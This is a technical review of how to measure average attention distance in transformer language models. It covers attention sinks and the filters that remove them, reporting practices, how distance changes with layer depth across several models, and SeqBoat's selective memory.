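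Qwen3-Next uses such gates, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026). Kimi K3 has them in its full-attention layers, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026). But gating did not reproduce the published reduction in that paper's test models, which had only about one million parameters. Measuring the sink in each model is safer than inferring it from the design.

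Gated heads can also distort the average attention distance. A query's softmax weights sum to one even if the gate removes almost all of its output, so that query counts as much as one whose output passes through. Weighting each query's distance by the average size of its gate would partly correct for this.

### Removing sinks from the measurement

It is better to filter the sink out of the recorded weights than to change the model's input. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a start marker at the beginning of every sequence, then ran it without the marker. The sink disappeared, but the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Distances measured without the marker would come from a model that no longer works properly.

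One option is to drop the first token. Another is to drop every key whose average received attention exceeds a threshold. Gu and colleagues calculate that average by dividing the total attention a key receives by the number of queries that can attend to it. The four keys in the example have averages of 0.575, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

These rules give the following results in the example, depending on whether the researcher pools the remaining attention or rescales each query:

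| Rule | Keys dropped | Average distance, pooled | Average distance, each query rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | None | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Drop the first token | 1 | 0.353 | 0.375 |
| Drop keys averaging above 0.3 | 1 | 0.353 | 0.375 |
| Drop keys averaging above 0.25 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |

The uniform reference has to follow the same rule. Without the first key, equal weights give (N − 2) ÷ 4 when each query's remaining weights are rescaled, or 0.5 here. Excluding that key moves the head from 10% above its reference to 25% below it.

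#### What each filter can wrongly discard

Dropping the first token is simple and easy to reproduce, but the token can carry content if the text has no start marker. In a prompt that begins with a person's name, a later query may attend to the first token because the name is relevant. Dropping only the first token also leaves any other sinks in place, such as the first newline in Mistral-7B.

A threshold can find sinks at any position, but it can also remove a content token that many queries use, such as a fact that every token of an answer attends to. Gu and colleagues found no principled way to choose the threshold. The right value also depends on the length of the text. The average key gets about 0.05% of the attention in a 2,048-token window and 5% in a 20-token sentence, so a key with 5% gets about 100 times the average in the window but only the average in the sentence.

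The threshold should apply to a key's average weight over many queries, because applying it to single weights would remove the 0.6 weight from "were" to "dogs" in the earlier example. Rizwan and colleagues also skip the first query when they measure the sink, because that query can only attend to itself. In the four-token example, skipping it lowers the first token's average from 0.575 to 0.433.

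Oskin drops the start marker, the first 64 positions, every newline and any key with more than 5% of the window's attention. Combining these rules catches more sinks, but the first 64 positions may include a title or the main characters' names. They are also the most distant tokens for most queries, so discarding genuine attention to them biases the average distance downward. Ordinary newlines may matter too, for instance in code or lists.

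#### Rescaling or pooling

Rescaling discards information about how active a head was. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows this with a short derivation. If the sink's value is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

(1 − sink weight) × average of the other tokens' values, using rescaled weights

The factor in front works like a gate on the head's output. Suppose nine queries each put 99% of their attention on the sink and 1% on a token 1,000 back, and a tenth puts all of its attention on a token 10 back. Rescaling each query's non-sink attention to sum to one and then averaging across queries gives a mean distance of 901 tokens, most of it from queries at which the head was almost inactive. Pooling the non-sink attention across queries before averaging gives about 92 tokens.

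Pooling is usually better for describing where the active attention goes, but it gives little weight to a query that uses 10% of its attention to retrieve a fact needed for the answer. Reporting both results shows whether the choice matters.

### Heads that are nearly always idle

Oskin counted how often each head in Mistral-7B put at least 90% of its attention on sink keys. Half the heads did so for fewer than 3.8% of queries, but a quarter did so for more than 22.6%. When most of a head's attention goes to a sink, its filtered distance depends on the small remainder, which may be mostly noise.

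Idle heads also complicate a layer's average. After filtering, heads have different total weights, so averaging their distances no longer gives the same answer as pooling their attention. Suppose one head has 50% of its attention left, all of it 10 tokens back, and another has 1% left, all of it 1,000 tokens back. Averaging the two distances gives 505 tokens, but pooling the attention gives about 29.

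Excluding heads that look idle can remove rare but useful behavior from the measurement. For example, the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B would look idle on a text with few apostrophes. It is better to report how much attention each head places outside the sink and to check its most active queries separately.

### Length, position and token size

Sequence length affects the average attention distance even of a head without a sink. Running the same model on texts of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens helps separate this effect from that of a sink. If a head's average distance doubles, the head may be spreading its attention over the whole text or using a sink at the start. If the distance doubles with the sink included but barely changes with it filtered out, the sink caused the increase. The sink's strength can also depend on length. Gu and colleagues found that fewer heads exceeded their sink threshold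 on longer sequences, so they fixed the length at 64 tokens for comparisons.

Early queries have little text behind them, so they lower the average distance, especially in short sequences. Consider a head that attends exactly 100 tokens back when it can, and to the first token otherwise. Its average distance is 95 in a 1,024-token sequence but only 61 in a 128-token sequence. A plot of distance against query position shows this effect as a line that rises for the first 100 positions and then stays flat.

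Padding, the filler that makes sequences in a batch equally long, can have a similar effect. If a 600-token text is padded to 1,024 and the program sets the padding rows to zero but still divides by 1,024, the average is 41% too low. If the padding comes before the text, a filter that drops the first column removes padding instead of the sink. Measuring the same text alone and in a padded batch should reveal either error.

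When documents are joined into one sequence without a mask between them, a query can attend to an unrelated earlier document, and the measured distance then crosses the boundary. With a mask, documents act like the blocks in chunked attention, so the uniform reference for eight documents of 1,024 tokens each is about 256, not the 2,048 calculated from the full sequence. Each document may also have its own sink, so dropping only the first token of the whole sequence would miss most of them. A sudden change in distance at document boundaries is a sign of these problems.

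Barbero and colleagues trained one model with attention masked between documents and a start marker before each document. When they tested it on single texts, 83% of heads had a sink with the marker and 50% without it, while the prediction loss hardly changed. Two researchers could therefore get different raw distances from the same model and text just because their software handles the marker differently.

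Positions can also change when a system discards tokens. The streaming method of Xiao and colleagues numbers tokens by their place in the store. In their example, the store holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 while the model processes token 9, so token 9 gets position 7. Token 3 is then four positions back in the store but six back in the text. Average attention distance should be calculated from positions in the text.

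Tokens also differ in size, so a distance of 100 tokens covers 100 characters in a character-level model but about 400 if tokens average four characters. The same tokenizer may split code, or text in some languages, into smaller pieces than English prose. Measuring distance in characters as well as tokens makes such comparisons fairer. If two models look back different distances in tokens but the same distance in characters, the difference comes from the tokenizer.

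### What to report

Other researchers can compare or repeat a measurement only if the report of it states:

- the exact model, which layers use full or windowed attention, and whether heads have learned sinks or gates
- the kind of text, the number of sequences, their lengths in tokens, and the average number of characters per token
- whether each sequence had a start marker, and how the researcher handled padding and document boundaries
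- which queries count, and how much earlier text they had
- the distance formula, including whether it weights distances by attention and uses positions in the original text
- which keys the filter dropped, any threshold, and whether the researcher rescaled each query or pooled the remainder
- the share of attention dropped, by layer and preferably by head
- the order of averaging over queries, sequences and heads
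- the distance before and after filtering, each with its uniform reference, and the variation between heads

A report might state most of this in a few lines, as in this example for an invented layer with full causal attention: "The average distance was 909 tokens with the start marker, which received 58% of attention, and 45 without it. After removing the marker, we pooled the remaining attention over all heads and over queries 1,025 to 2,048 of 200 unpadded news articles. Equal weights would give about 768 with the marker and 767 without it."

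## How attention distance varies with depth and between heads

In longer texts and newer models, average attention distance sometimes grows with depth and sometimes alternates from layer to layer, and in one large census the balance of near and distant attention hardly changed with depth. Researchers often describe deeper layers as attending further back than shallow ones. *Latest Exact Match Attention* repeats this as a general description of softmax transformers, citing the learned spans of Sukhbaatar and colleagues and the measurements of Vig and Belinkov. Vig and Belinkov's measurements support the description, but they come from single sentences in a small model from 2019.

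### Single sentences in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov tested an earlier claim that deeper layers capture longer-distance relationships. They ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 English Wikipedia sentences, averaging 27.7 tokens each, and computed the pooled ratio for each of the 144 heads, excluding attention to the first token. The average distance was greatest in the deepest layers.

Distance did not increase steadily with depth. Counting from layer 0, it was shortest in layers 2 to 4 and longer in the two layers before them. Many heads in layers 0 and 1 spread their attention over all earlier tokens regardless of content, so their average distance was close to the uniform reference. Across all heads, distance had a correlation of 0.61 with entropy, which is high when a query spreads its attention widely. Heads with a long average distance were therefore often attending a little to many tokens rather than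 picking out a distant one.

Head 1 of layer 5 was a clear exception, with the greatest average distance of any head (14.2 tokens) but one of the lowest entropies. This is because it attends to individual words in repeated phrases, which often occur far apart. The standard deviation across heads was 3.6 tokens, and heads in the same layer differed widely. For example, in layer 11, the last layer, one head attends from the end of a noun phrase back to its main noun, while another attends from a comma to the place name just before it.

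Heads with short distances also put more of their attention on pairs of grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject (correlation with distance −0.73). Part of the reason is that nearby tokens are more likely to be related. In these sentences, adjacent tokens had a 42% chance of being grammatically related, compared with 2% for tokens ten positions apart. The head that put the most attention on related pairs just attends to the previous token.

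A 28-token sentence cannot contain a distance above 27, so these results cannot distinguish a deep head that always attends about ten tokens back from one that would attend thousands of tokens back in a book. They also include no attention between sentences. Dropping the first token removed little of the initial layers' attention but most of the attention of many deeper heads. Vig and Belinkov called for tests on much longer text.

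*DAM* (2025) shows that a head's attention pattern can change with the length of the text. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, one head in layer 11 had a clear sliding-window pattern in texts of 32 and 64 tokens, but the pattern had faded by 256 tokens. This head would have looked local if measured only on single sentences. A head in layer 26 attended more and more consistently to the same few tokens as the text grew. These are only individual heads, but they show that a ranking of heads by distance on short texts may not hold on long ones.

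### Longer passages in Mistral-7B

Oskin sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B by where it went. The texts were 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels, with 102,400 queries in total. After removing the sinks, Oskin found these shares:

| Where the attention went | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The query's own token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
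| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words 65 or more tokens back, such as articles and commas | 17.3% |
| Special targets at any distance, such as repeated text, sentence starts and numbers | 11.7% |

The first five rows add up to 52.5%, so about half the attention stayed within 64 tokens. Between 36% and 47% went further back, depending on whether the special targets were near or far.

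These shares changed little with depth. Oskin divided the layers into groups, and the near share was between 48% and 57% in every group. Distant content words received 18–19% throughout, and distant function words 13–22%. If deeper layers generally shifted their attention to distant content, the share for distant content words should have risen by more than one percentage point.

Oskin also labelled each head by the category that received most of its attention. Distant content was the top category for 490 heads, the previous token for 214, the band from 17 to 64 tokens back for 208, and the query's own token for 69. Every layer had some heads in the distant group. Their share peaked in the middle of the model, at 57% of the heads in layers 15 to 22, compared with 45% in the other layers.

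Most heads in Mistral-7B mix near and distant attention, so the labels make them look more specialized than they are. In the median head, the top category received only 23% of the attention. A head that spreads its attention widely will tend to be labeled "distant content" because that category covers up to about 2,000 positions, while "previous token" covers one.

The targets of distant attention vary more with depth than the amount does. The heads that attend most to distant function words are in layer 0, and Oskin found that this attention barely helped predict the next token. The heads best at copying from distant text are in the middle and later layers. Two layers could therefore have the same average attention distance for different reasons.

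### How both results can be true

Most of the Wikipedia sentences would fit within the 64 tokens that Oskin counts as near. If a layer's average distance rises from 4 tokens to 8, attention is still within that range, so the near share stays the same. Mistral-7B could therefore have nearly all of the variation found in GPT-2 without it showing up in the census.

Average distance could also grow with depth while the shares stay the same. Suppose 60% of a layer's attention goes an average of 15 tokens back and the other 40% goes more than 64 tokens back. If that 40% averages 200 tokens back, the layer's average distance is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 200 = 89 tokens. If it averages 1,000 tokens back, the layer's average is 409 tokens, with the same shares. The census gives shares and not averages, so it does not rule out such growth.

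The filters make a direct comparison even harder. Oskin discards the first 64 positions of each window, which would remove all of a 28-token sentence. The models and the kinds of text also differ. A histogram of distances for every layer of both models, on the same long texts and with the same filter, would show whether the models themselves differ.

### How attention falls with distance

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured the weight that goes to a token exactly 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 95 positions back. They used Wikipedia texts of up to 512 tokens and averaged over all layers and heads. These are the average weights on one token at selected distances:

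| Tokens back | GPT-2, 12 layers | LLaMA-3.2-1B, 16 layers | OPT-1.3B, 24 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.0184 | 0.0110 | 0.0113 |
| 10 | 0.0089 | 0.0061 | 0.0070 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0037 | 0.0048 |
| 50 | 0.0019 | 0.0016 | 0.0024 |
| 80 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 | 0.0021 |

In each model, the attention weight drops steeply until about 40 to 50 tokens back and then levels off, except for a jump at exactly 100 tokens. In LLaMA, the weight at that distance is more than three times its value at 5 tokens. Dangal and Shakya attribute the jump to the attention sink, because their sampling placed the first token at that distance, and they excluded the data point.

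They also suggest that attention falls more slowly in deeper models, since it fell fastest in GPT-2 and slowest in OPT. Three models are weak evidence for that, especially because they also differ in size, training data and how they represent position.

Although each token on the plateau receives only 0.0015 of a query's attention, every additional 100 tokens together receive 15%. This is compatible with Oskin's finding that more than a third of non-sink attention goes beyond 64 tokens. Dangal and Shakya compare the plateau with 1/80, or 0.0125, the weight each token would receive if a query spread its attention equally over only 80 tokens. With 300 tokens available, the equal weight would be 0.0033, so the plateau is much closer to an even spread than their comparison suggests.

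The study reports entropy by layer, not distance, and each model has a different profile. In OPT, entropy fell from 3.91 at layer 1, equivalent to an even spread over 50 tokens, to 0.79 at layer 23, or about two tokens. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it was 0.91 at layer 3, 2.25 at layer 8 and 1.02 at layer 14, so attention was broadest in the middle layers. In GPT-2, it rose and fell across layers and ended high. A layer that puts most of its attention on a sink also has low entropy, so a low value does not mean that the layer attends mainly to nearby tokens.

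#### What happened when they changed the attention

Dangal and Shakya then tested whether shifting attention changes what a model can do. Before the softmax, they added a constant to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all layers and heads. They chose these tokens because they suspected function words pass context through a text, from one to the next. The largest constant raised attention to such tokens five positions back by 16–24%.

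The extra attention brought no overall benefit. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net change of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, though that result comes from only two runs.

Function words mattered in at least one model. At 16 of the 21 distances tested, replacing prepositions with newlines hurt OPT's predictions more than replacing the same number of content words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through the information in their vectors, and that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior without determining it.

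The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It confirmed the increase in attention only at five tokens, so the increase may have been much smaller at the 40 to 90 tokens where no benefit was found. It also raised attention to all function words at once, so attention to the one word that a prediction depends on could still be essential.

A retrieval test in the same study is harder to interpret. The models read four invented facts and had to rank the right name above three others. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention falls more slowly with distance in OPT, so its better result is consistent with the rate of decline affecting retrieval, although Dangal and Shakya present it as evidence that the rate does not predict retrieval. A better argument for their view is that both models did worse at 10 tokens, with success rates of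 about 36%, even though a single token at that distance gets more attention. However, changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have affected the results.

### Newer language models

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) measured each head's average attention distance in very long contexts, while two Qwen models worked through tasks with tools, such as fixing software or searching the web. In most layers of Qwen3-235B, most heads attended far back and a minority stayed local. The exceptions were some early layers and layers around layer 70, so distance did not increase steadily with depth.

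The measurement covers only sentences in which the model was reasoning about what to do, and only the 128 tokens that received the most attention. Those would often include a sink at the start of the context, tens of thousands of tokens back. Sinks are probably not the whole explanation, though. Qwen3-Next showed the same pattern in its full-attention layers, which have gates of the kind that greatly reduced sinks in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Only every fourth layer of Qwen3-Next uses full attention. The others use linear attention, which summarizes the past in a running state, and they drew on shorter distances, so the average distance rises and falls repeatedly through the model.

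Layers can also alternate between attending widely and attending narrowly when they all have the same design. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) estimated how many earlier reasoning steps each layer attends to in a small model. Layer 0 attended across more than five steps, while layer 1 attended mainly to the previous step. This alternation continued up to layer 13, and layers 14 to 27 mostly attended widely. Averages over groups of neighboring layers, like those in Oskin's census, would hide such a pattern.

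Some studies find the narrowest attention in the middle of the model. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) measured how widely models spread their attention over the cells of a table, which shows concentration rather than distance. Layer 0 attended to the entire table, the middle layers concentrated on fewer cells, and attention widened again in the last layers.

Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, measured the distances between tokens to which a head in BERT gave similar output vectors, using 128-token inputs. These distances were almost random in layer 1, nearly all very short in layer 6, and slightly longer in layer 11, which resembles the dip after the first layers in GPT-2. However, they are not attention distances, because two tokens can have similar outputs when, for example, both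 attend to the same comma.

Sinks can also remove any sign of local attention in early layers. In a two-layer transformer that processed arithmetic expressions, *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) found that both layers put almost all their attention on a few positions near the start. The paper divides average attention distance by sequence length. On this scale, a head that always attended to the first token would score about one half, compared with about one third for a head that weighted all positions equally.

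#### Changes within one head

A head's distance also varies from one token to the next. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, recorded attention while Qwen3-4B-Base solved school math problems. They selected the heads with the shortest average distances, for example the lowest 30%, and tracked those heads' distances through the response, counting any distance above 10 tokens as 10.

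Attention distance varied even within these local heads. Within a familiar phrase such as "by the way", they attended to the nearest tokens. At the start of a new phrase, they attended further back, usually at points where the model's prediction of the next token was less certain. A head's average distance therefore depends partly on how often new phrases start in the text. A comparison of layers should use the same texts for every layer, preferably of more than one kind.

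### Brain recordings and images

The clearest increase in attention distance with depth comes from a model of brain activity. In *MEG-XL*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on magnetoencephalography recordings, which measure the magnetic fields the brain produces. The model learns to fill in hidden three-second blocks of a recording and can attend forwards and backwards in time.

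One study trained versions of the same model on contexts of different lengths, up to 150 seconds, and then gave every version 150 seconds of input. For each layer, it computed the average attention distance, which would be about 50 seconds if all positions were weighted equally. The versions trained on long contexts attended locally in the early layers and progressively further away in later ones. The versions trained on short contexts spread their attention over the whole recording from the first layer onwards.

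All versions had the same number of layers, so stacking layers does not by itself produce a progression from local to wide attention. Training on long contexts seems to matter. However, if a model was trained on only a few seconds, its training did not include most of the distances in a 150-second recording, and its attention may be spread evenly because it fails to handle them. Measuring each version at its own training length would show whether its attention is also diffuse at that length.

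In models that answer questions about images, attention can become narrower with depth. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image. Layers 6 to 11 paid little attention to the image, and layers 16 to 26 concentrated on the region containing the answer. These results show the location of attention within the image but don't measure its distance. Distance in tokens would be misleading for images, because when a model reads an image row by row, a patch and the one directly below it are a whole row apart.

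### Why local attention might come first

When attention distance increases with depth, the usual explanation is that a model has to assemble local pieces before it can compare distant ones. Suppose the earlier example sentence read "The dogs that Maria saw near the old bridges were barking". Both "dogs" and "bridges" are plural nouns, but "bridges", the closer one, is not the subject of "were". One layer can use short-range attention to record in the vector for "bridges" that the word follows "near the old". A head in a later layer can then use that information to rule out "bridges".

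Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* that a transformer can analyze a whole sentence this way. In their construction, each layer in the first half combines results for shorter stretches of text into results for stretches one token longer. In layer 5, for example, each token attends to tokens exactly five positions away. The second half of the layers then works back from long stretches to short ones. Attention distance would therefore grow up to the middle of the model and then shrink, so a model can assemble local pieces first without its last layers attending furthest.

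The construction shows that the method is possible but doesn't show that trained models use it. For sentences of 25 tokens, the exact version needs about 50 layers with 1,600 heads each, compared with 12 layers of 12 heads in BERT. An approximate version needs only 15 heads per layer, but still about 50 layers.

The way trained models handle repeated text is evidence that they depend on local attention in early layers. Suppose a novel mentions "Maria Lopez" and, many pages later, "Maria" again. A head that attends to whatever followed "Maria" last time has to find "Lopez" by its key, so that key must contain information about the preceding token, which an earlier layer has to supply.

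Oskin's measurements fit this account. In Mistral-7B, a key received 1.7 times the usual attention for its distance if the token before it matched the query's token, and 3.8 times the usual attention if the two tokens before it matched the query's last two. Keys also contained traces of nearby tokens, strongest for the closest ones. Oskin used the model's weights to trace where 248 of the heads that attend to distant text get this information. For 167 of them, the strongest source was a head in layer 0 or 1. Those source heads put 49% of their attention on the previous token, compared with 1.8% for heads in general. Oskin did not switch any of these heads off, so the link remains an inference from the weights.

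A task with many dependent steps shows the progression more directly. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tested models on programs whose lines form a chain, so that finding a value means tracing it through earlier lines. Qwen3-8B attended at most 2 lines back in layers 16 to 18, then 3, 4, 6 and 7 lines back in layers 19 to 22. Each layer started from what the previous ones had worked out, so together these seven layers traced the value through 13 lines, although none attended more than 7 lines back.

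This progression may not be typical of an ordinary model. In programs with two interleaved chains, heads in layers 20 to 24 put 62–89% of their attention on the right chain, compared with 3–21% in the frozen model. Much of the pattern therefore seems to come from the small set of extra weights trained for the task.

The same paper tested models that run one set of layers repeatedly. One of them, Huginn, attended 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 lines back in its first eight passes. The weights were the same in each pass, so the increase must come from changes in the vectors. This is the strongest sign that attention can reach further because earlier steps have combined nearby information, at least on a task that requires it.

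The explanation does not require every head in the early layers to be local. In layer 0 of Mistral-7B, a few heads could supply later layers with information about neighboring tokens while others attend to distant function words. The explanation could therefore hold even if the balance of near and distant attention is similar across layers, and an average distance that grows with depth does not prove it. A direct test would disable the short-range heads in the early layers and check whether later heads can still find the right distant tokens. Rae and Razavi's experiments, which shortened the memory of selected layers, address the related question of which layers need distant context at all.

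## When the span exceeds the memory size

The layers measured so far could attend to either the whole text or a window of neighboring tokens. SeqBoat, the model from *Sparse Modular Activation for Efficient Sequence Modeling*, stores only selected tokens. One of its layers had an average span of 245 tokens, although its memory held only 16. A span that long is possible only if the layer selects very few tokens, so the span depends partly on how often the layer selects them.

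### How SeqBoat selects tokens

A SeqBoat layer processes a sequence in five steps:

1. A state-space layer processes every token. It carries a running state along the sequence, so each output combines the current token with a fading record of others.
2. A small gate computes two scores from each output, one for using attention and one for skipping it. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the higher one decides.
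3. The tokens that the gate selects form a shorter sequence, in their original order.
4. Attention runs over the shorter sequence. Each selected token attends to the nearest w entries, half of them on each side if the model is bidirectional.
5. The layer puts the results back at their original positions and adds them to the state-space outputs. Tokens that the gate skipped get nothing from attention.

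The program builds the shorter sequence by marking each selected token with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then numbering the selected tokens with a running count. If the gate selects "dogs", "saw", "bridge" and "were" from the earlier example sentence, "dogs" is three entries before "were" in the shorter sequence, though it is eight tokens before "were" in the original sentence. A distance measured in the shorter sequence could never exceed w.

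During generation, the memory holds the latest w selected tokens, and each newly selected token replaces the oldest. A token can stay available for thousands of steps if the gate selects few tokens after it. If the gate selects every token, the memory becomes an ordinary sliding window.

The limit of w entries is there to reduce computation during training. A gate with random initial weights selects about half of all tokens, so without the limit, the computation needed for attention would still grow with the square of the sequence length early in training.

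The training objective doesn't penalize attention, but the gate still learns to skip tokens. In a version with no memory limit, the layers near the input used attention much less than the higher ones. On a text classification task, the first three layers stopped using attention, so they have no average span.

### The measured spans

The paper reports average spans on two tasks. In Pathfinder, the model decides whether a path connects two points in a 32 × 32 pixel image, which it receives as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. On enwik8, a collection of Wikipedia text, it predicts the next character. The Pathfinder averages come from 100 sequences, and the enwik8 averages come from a single sequence of 8,192 characters.

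Pathfinder models with 16, 32 or 64 memory slots had average spans far longer than their memories, and so did an enwik8 model with 512 slots. In the six-layer Pathfinder model with 16 slots, layer 3 had an average span of 245. That is 72% of the uniform reference of 341, the average span if the layer attended equally to the entire image. A plain bidirectional window of 16 neighbors would have an average distance of about 4 under equal weights, half the reference value that the paper uses.

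Each row of the image takes up 32 positions, so a distance of 245 can mean seven or eight rows, about a quarter of the image's height. That is still well beyond the eight positions that a plain window of this size reaches on each side, but it is not as far as 245 words would be in a text.

The text result has a different weakness. Nearby characters in one sequence share most of their stored entries, so thousands of queries from one passage provide little evidence about how the span varies across passages.

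### How few tokens the layer must select

The average span gives a rough estimate of how many pixels the gate selected. For example, if the selected pixels were evenly spaced and each query gave equal weight to eight of them on each side, the distances would range from 1 to 8 gaps and average 4.5. An average span of 245 pixels would then imply a gap of about 54 pixels, which means the gate selected about 19 of the 1,024 pixels.

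With so few selected pixels, most queries have fewer than eight on one side. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to about 17. The selected pixels do not have to be evenly spaced. If they form clusters but still stretch across the image, some distances shrink and others grow, and the average stays the same apart from effects at the ends.

Unequal weights matter more, because queries could put all their weight on their most distant keys. Even then, at most 16 queries can attend across the gap between any two neighboring selected pixels, eight from each side. The average distances of all the queries therefore add up to at most 16 × 1,023 = 16,368. If their mean is 245, there can be at most 66 queries, about 6% of the pixels.

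The same argument gives a limit for any SeqBoat layer:

average span × share of tokens selected ≤ memory size

A span can therefore be 15 times the memory size only if the gate skips at least 14 of every 15 tokens. Under the same limit, the average could not have exceeded 16 if each skipped pixel had counted as a distance of zero, so the paper's average must cover only the selected pixels.

Skipped tokens contribute no keys or queries, so at least 94% of the pixels in layer 3 got nothing from attention. In an ordinary attention layer, an average distance of 245 would be an average over all 1,024 queries.

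A long span also does not show that the gate selected useful pixels. Even a gate that picked 17 pixels at random would have an average span of about 230 under equal weights. A good test would be to train the same model with a gate that always selects every 60th pixel. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would come from spreading the memory over the image rather than from choosing particular pixels.

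All of these estimates depend on the reported average. The share of pixels selected in layer 3 would check them directly, but the paper does not give it for the 16-slot model. It reports that the version with no memory limit used attention much more on Pathfinder than on text tasks. A layer that selects only 2% of the pixels would differ greatly from that, though a model may well learn to select fewer when it has only 16 slots.

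### Whether the span proves long-range interaction

*Sparse Modular Activation for Efficient Sequence Modeling* says the span of 245 "directly proves" that the memory can enable long-term interactions. The span shows that the layer had access to distant pixels, but an interaction also requires the query to use them, and the paper does not say whether it weighted the distances by attention.

The missing detail matters especially for Pathfinder because the image models give zero weight to any key with a negative score. Suppose a query has 16 keys spaced 54 pixels apart, and only one of the two nearest keys gets a positive score. All the attention then goes to a key 54 pixels away. The unweighted average distance would still be about 245 pixels, because it would include the 15 keys with zero weight.

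The README for the released code (Ren, 2023) lists the code for the layer, the functions that build the shorter sequence and restore the original one, and scripts for training and testing. It mentions no script for measuring spans, so it does not settle the question. Another researcher could use the training scripts to repeat the experiment and record the selected positions and their attention weights.

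#### The other route for information

The state-space layer can carry information over the same distances without attention. In SeqBoat, it keeps several moving averages for each entry of a token's vector. In simplified form, each one follows this rule:

new state = α × input + (1 − αδ) × old state

The model learns α and δ, which lie between 0 and 1. If αδ is 0.1, a token's contribution falls to about 0.5% after 50 steps. If αδ is 0.01, about 8.5% is left after 245 steps. Averages that decay this slowly could carry some information across the whole span.

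The two routes also mix, because SeqBoat computes queries and keys from the state-space outputs. The vector at a selected pixel may already contain information about many of the pixels around it, so a query that attends 245 positions away could pick up information about pixels closer or further away than that.

Two state-space models solve Pathfinder without any attention. S4 reached 94.01% on the test images, and the later S5 reached 95.33%. SeqBoat with 256 slots reached 96.35%. An ordinary transformer, which can attend to every pixel directly, reached only 71.83%. A model therefore doesn't need attention to distant pixels to solve this task, and such attention isn't enough by itself.

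These scores do not show that SeqBoat could work without attention, because its state-space layer is less expressive than S4. Removing attention from a trained SeqBoat model, or training one without it, would measure how much the state-space layer contributes. The paper's ablations, which change one part of the design at a time, do not include a model without attention.

### Accuracy with a small memory

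The accuracy results are better evidence that the memory helps. With only 16 slots, SeqBoat got about 90% of Pathfinder images right. MEGA-chunk, which divides the sequence into separate blocks for attention, generally stayed near 50% with blocks smaller than 128. Guessing would also get about 50%, since Pathfinder is a yes-or-no task.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit of selecting tokens, because blocks have boundaries that attention cannot cross. A sliding window is a fairer comparison. The paper trained versions of SeqBoat in which every token used attention, either in a sliding window or in blocks, with these validation accuracies:

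| How attention is limited | Size | Pathfinder | ListOps | Image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected tokens | 256 | 96.34% | 59.05% | 90.36% |
| Sliding window | 256 | 96.08% | 59.00% | 90.12% |
| Separate blocks | 256 | 93.91% | 58.35% | 86.46% |
| Selected tokens | 32 | 92.97% | 58.70% | 78.16% |
| Sliding window | 32 | 82.05% | 53.90% | 75.58% |

ListOps asks for the result of nested operations on lists of digits, and Image asks for the type of object in a small picture.

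Selecting tokens instead of using a sliding window made almost no difference at size 256. Shrinking the sliding window from 256 to 32 lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on Pathfinder, 5.1 on ListOps and 14.5 on Image. At size 32, selecting tokens recovered 10.9 of the points lost on Pathfinder and nearly all of those lost on ListOps, but only 2.6 of those lost on Image.

Selection therefore seems most useful when the memory is small and a few distant tokens contain the information the task needs. Recognizing an object may require many pixels at once, and a wider span would not then make up for having few slots. The table cannot be used to test this explanation because it does not include spans, which the paper measured only for Pathfinder and enwik8.

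Letting each query attend to more selected tokens did not always improve accuracy. On Pathfinder, test accuracy was 95.87% with no limit on the number of selected tokens and 96.35% with 256 slots. On Path-X, a version of the task with 16,384 pixels, it was 95.28% with no limit and 96.68% with 512 slots.

There is no similar evidence for text. The paper reports prediction error on enwik8 only for a model with 1,024 slots. That model and MEGA, a comparable hybrid model, had errors within 0.01 bits per character of each other. It is unknown whether the 512-slot model's long spans improved its predictions.

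### Giving each token its own lifetime

SeqBoat drops a token when enough newer ones have arrived, even if the old one is still useful. Expire-Span, an earlier method by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, computes a lifetime for each token from its vector:

lifetime = maximum span × sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the token's vector, and the model learns w and b. The sigmoid function gives a number between 0 and 1. When a token's lifetime runs out, its weight fades to zero and the layer can delete it. A penalty on long lifetimes keeps the memory small.

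All tokens can still send queries, even those with short lifetimes, so SeqBoat's limit on the average span does not apply. Suppose 1 token in 100 stays for 16,000 steps and the rest stay for 10. Once the memory is full, it holds about 160 long-lived tokens, which are on average 8,000 steps old, and 10 short-lived ones. A query that spread its attention evenly over all 170 would have an average distance of about 7,500 tokens.

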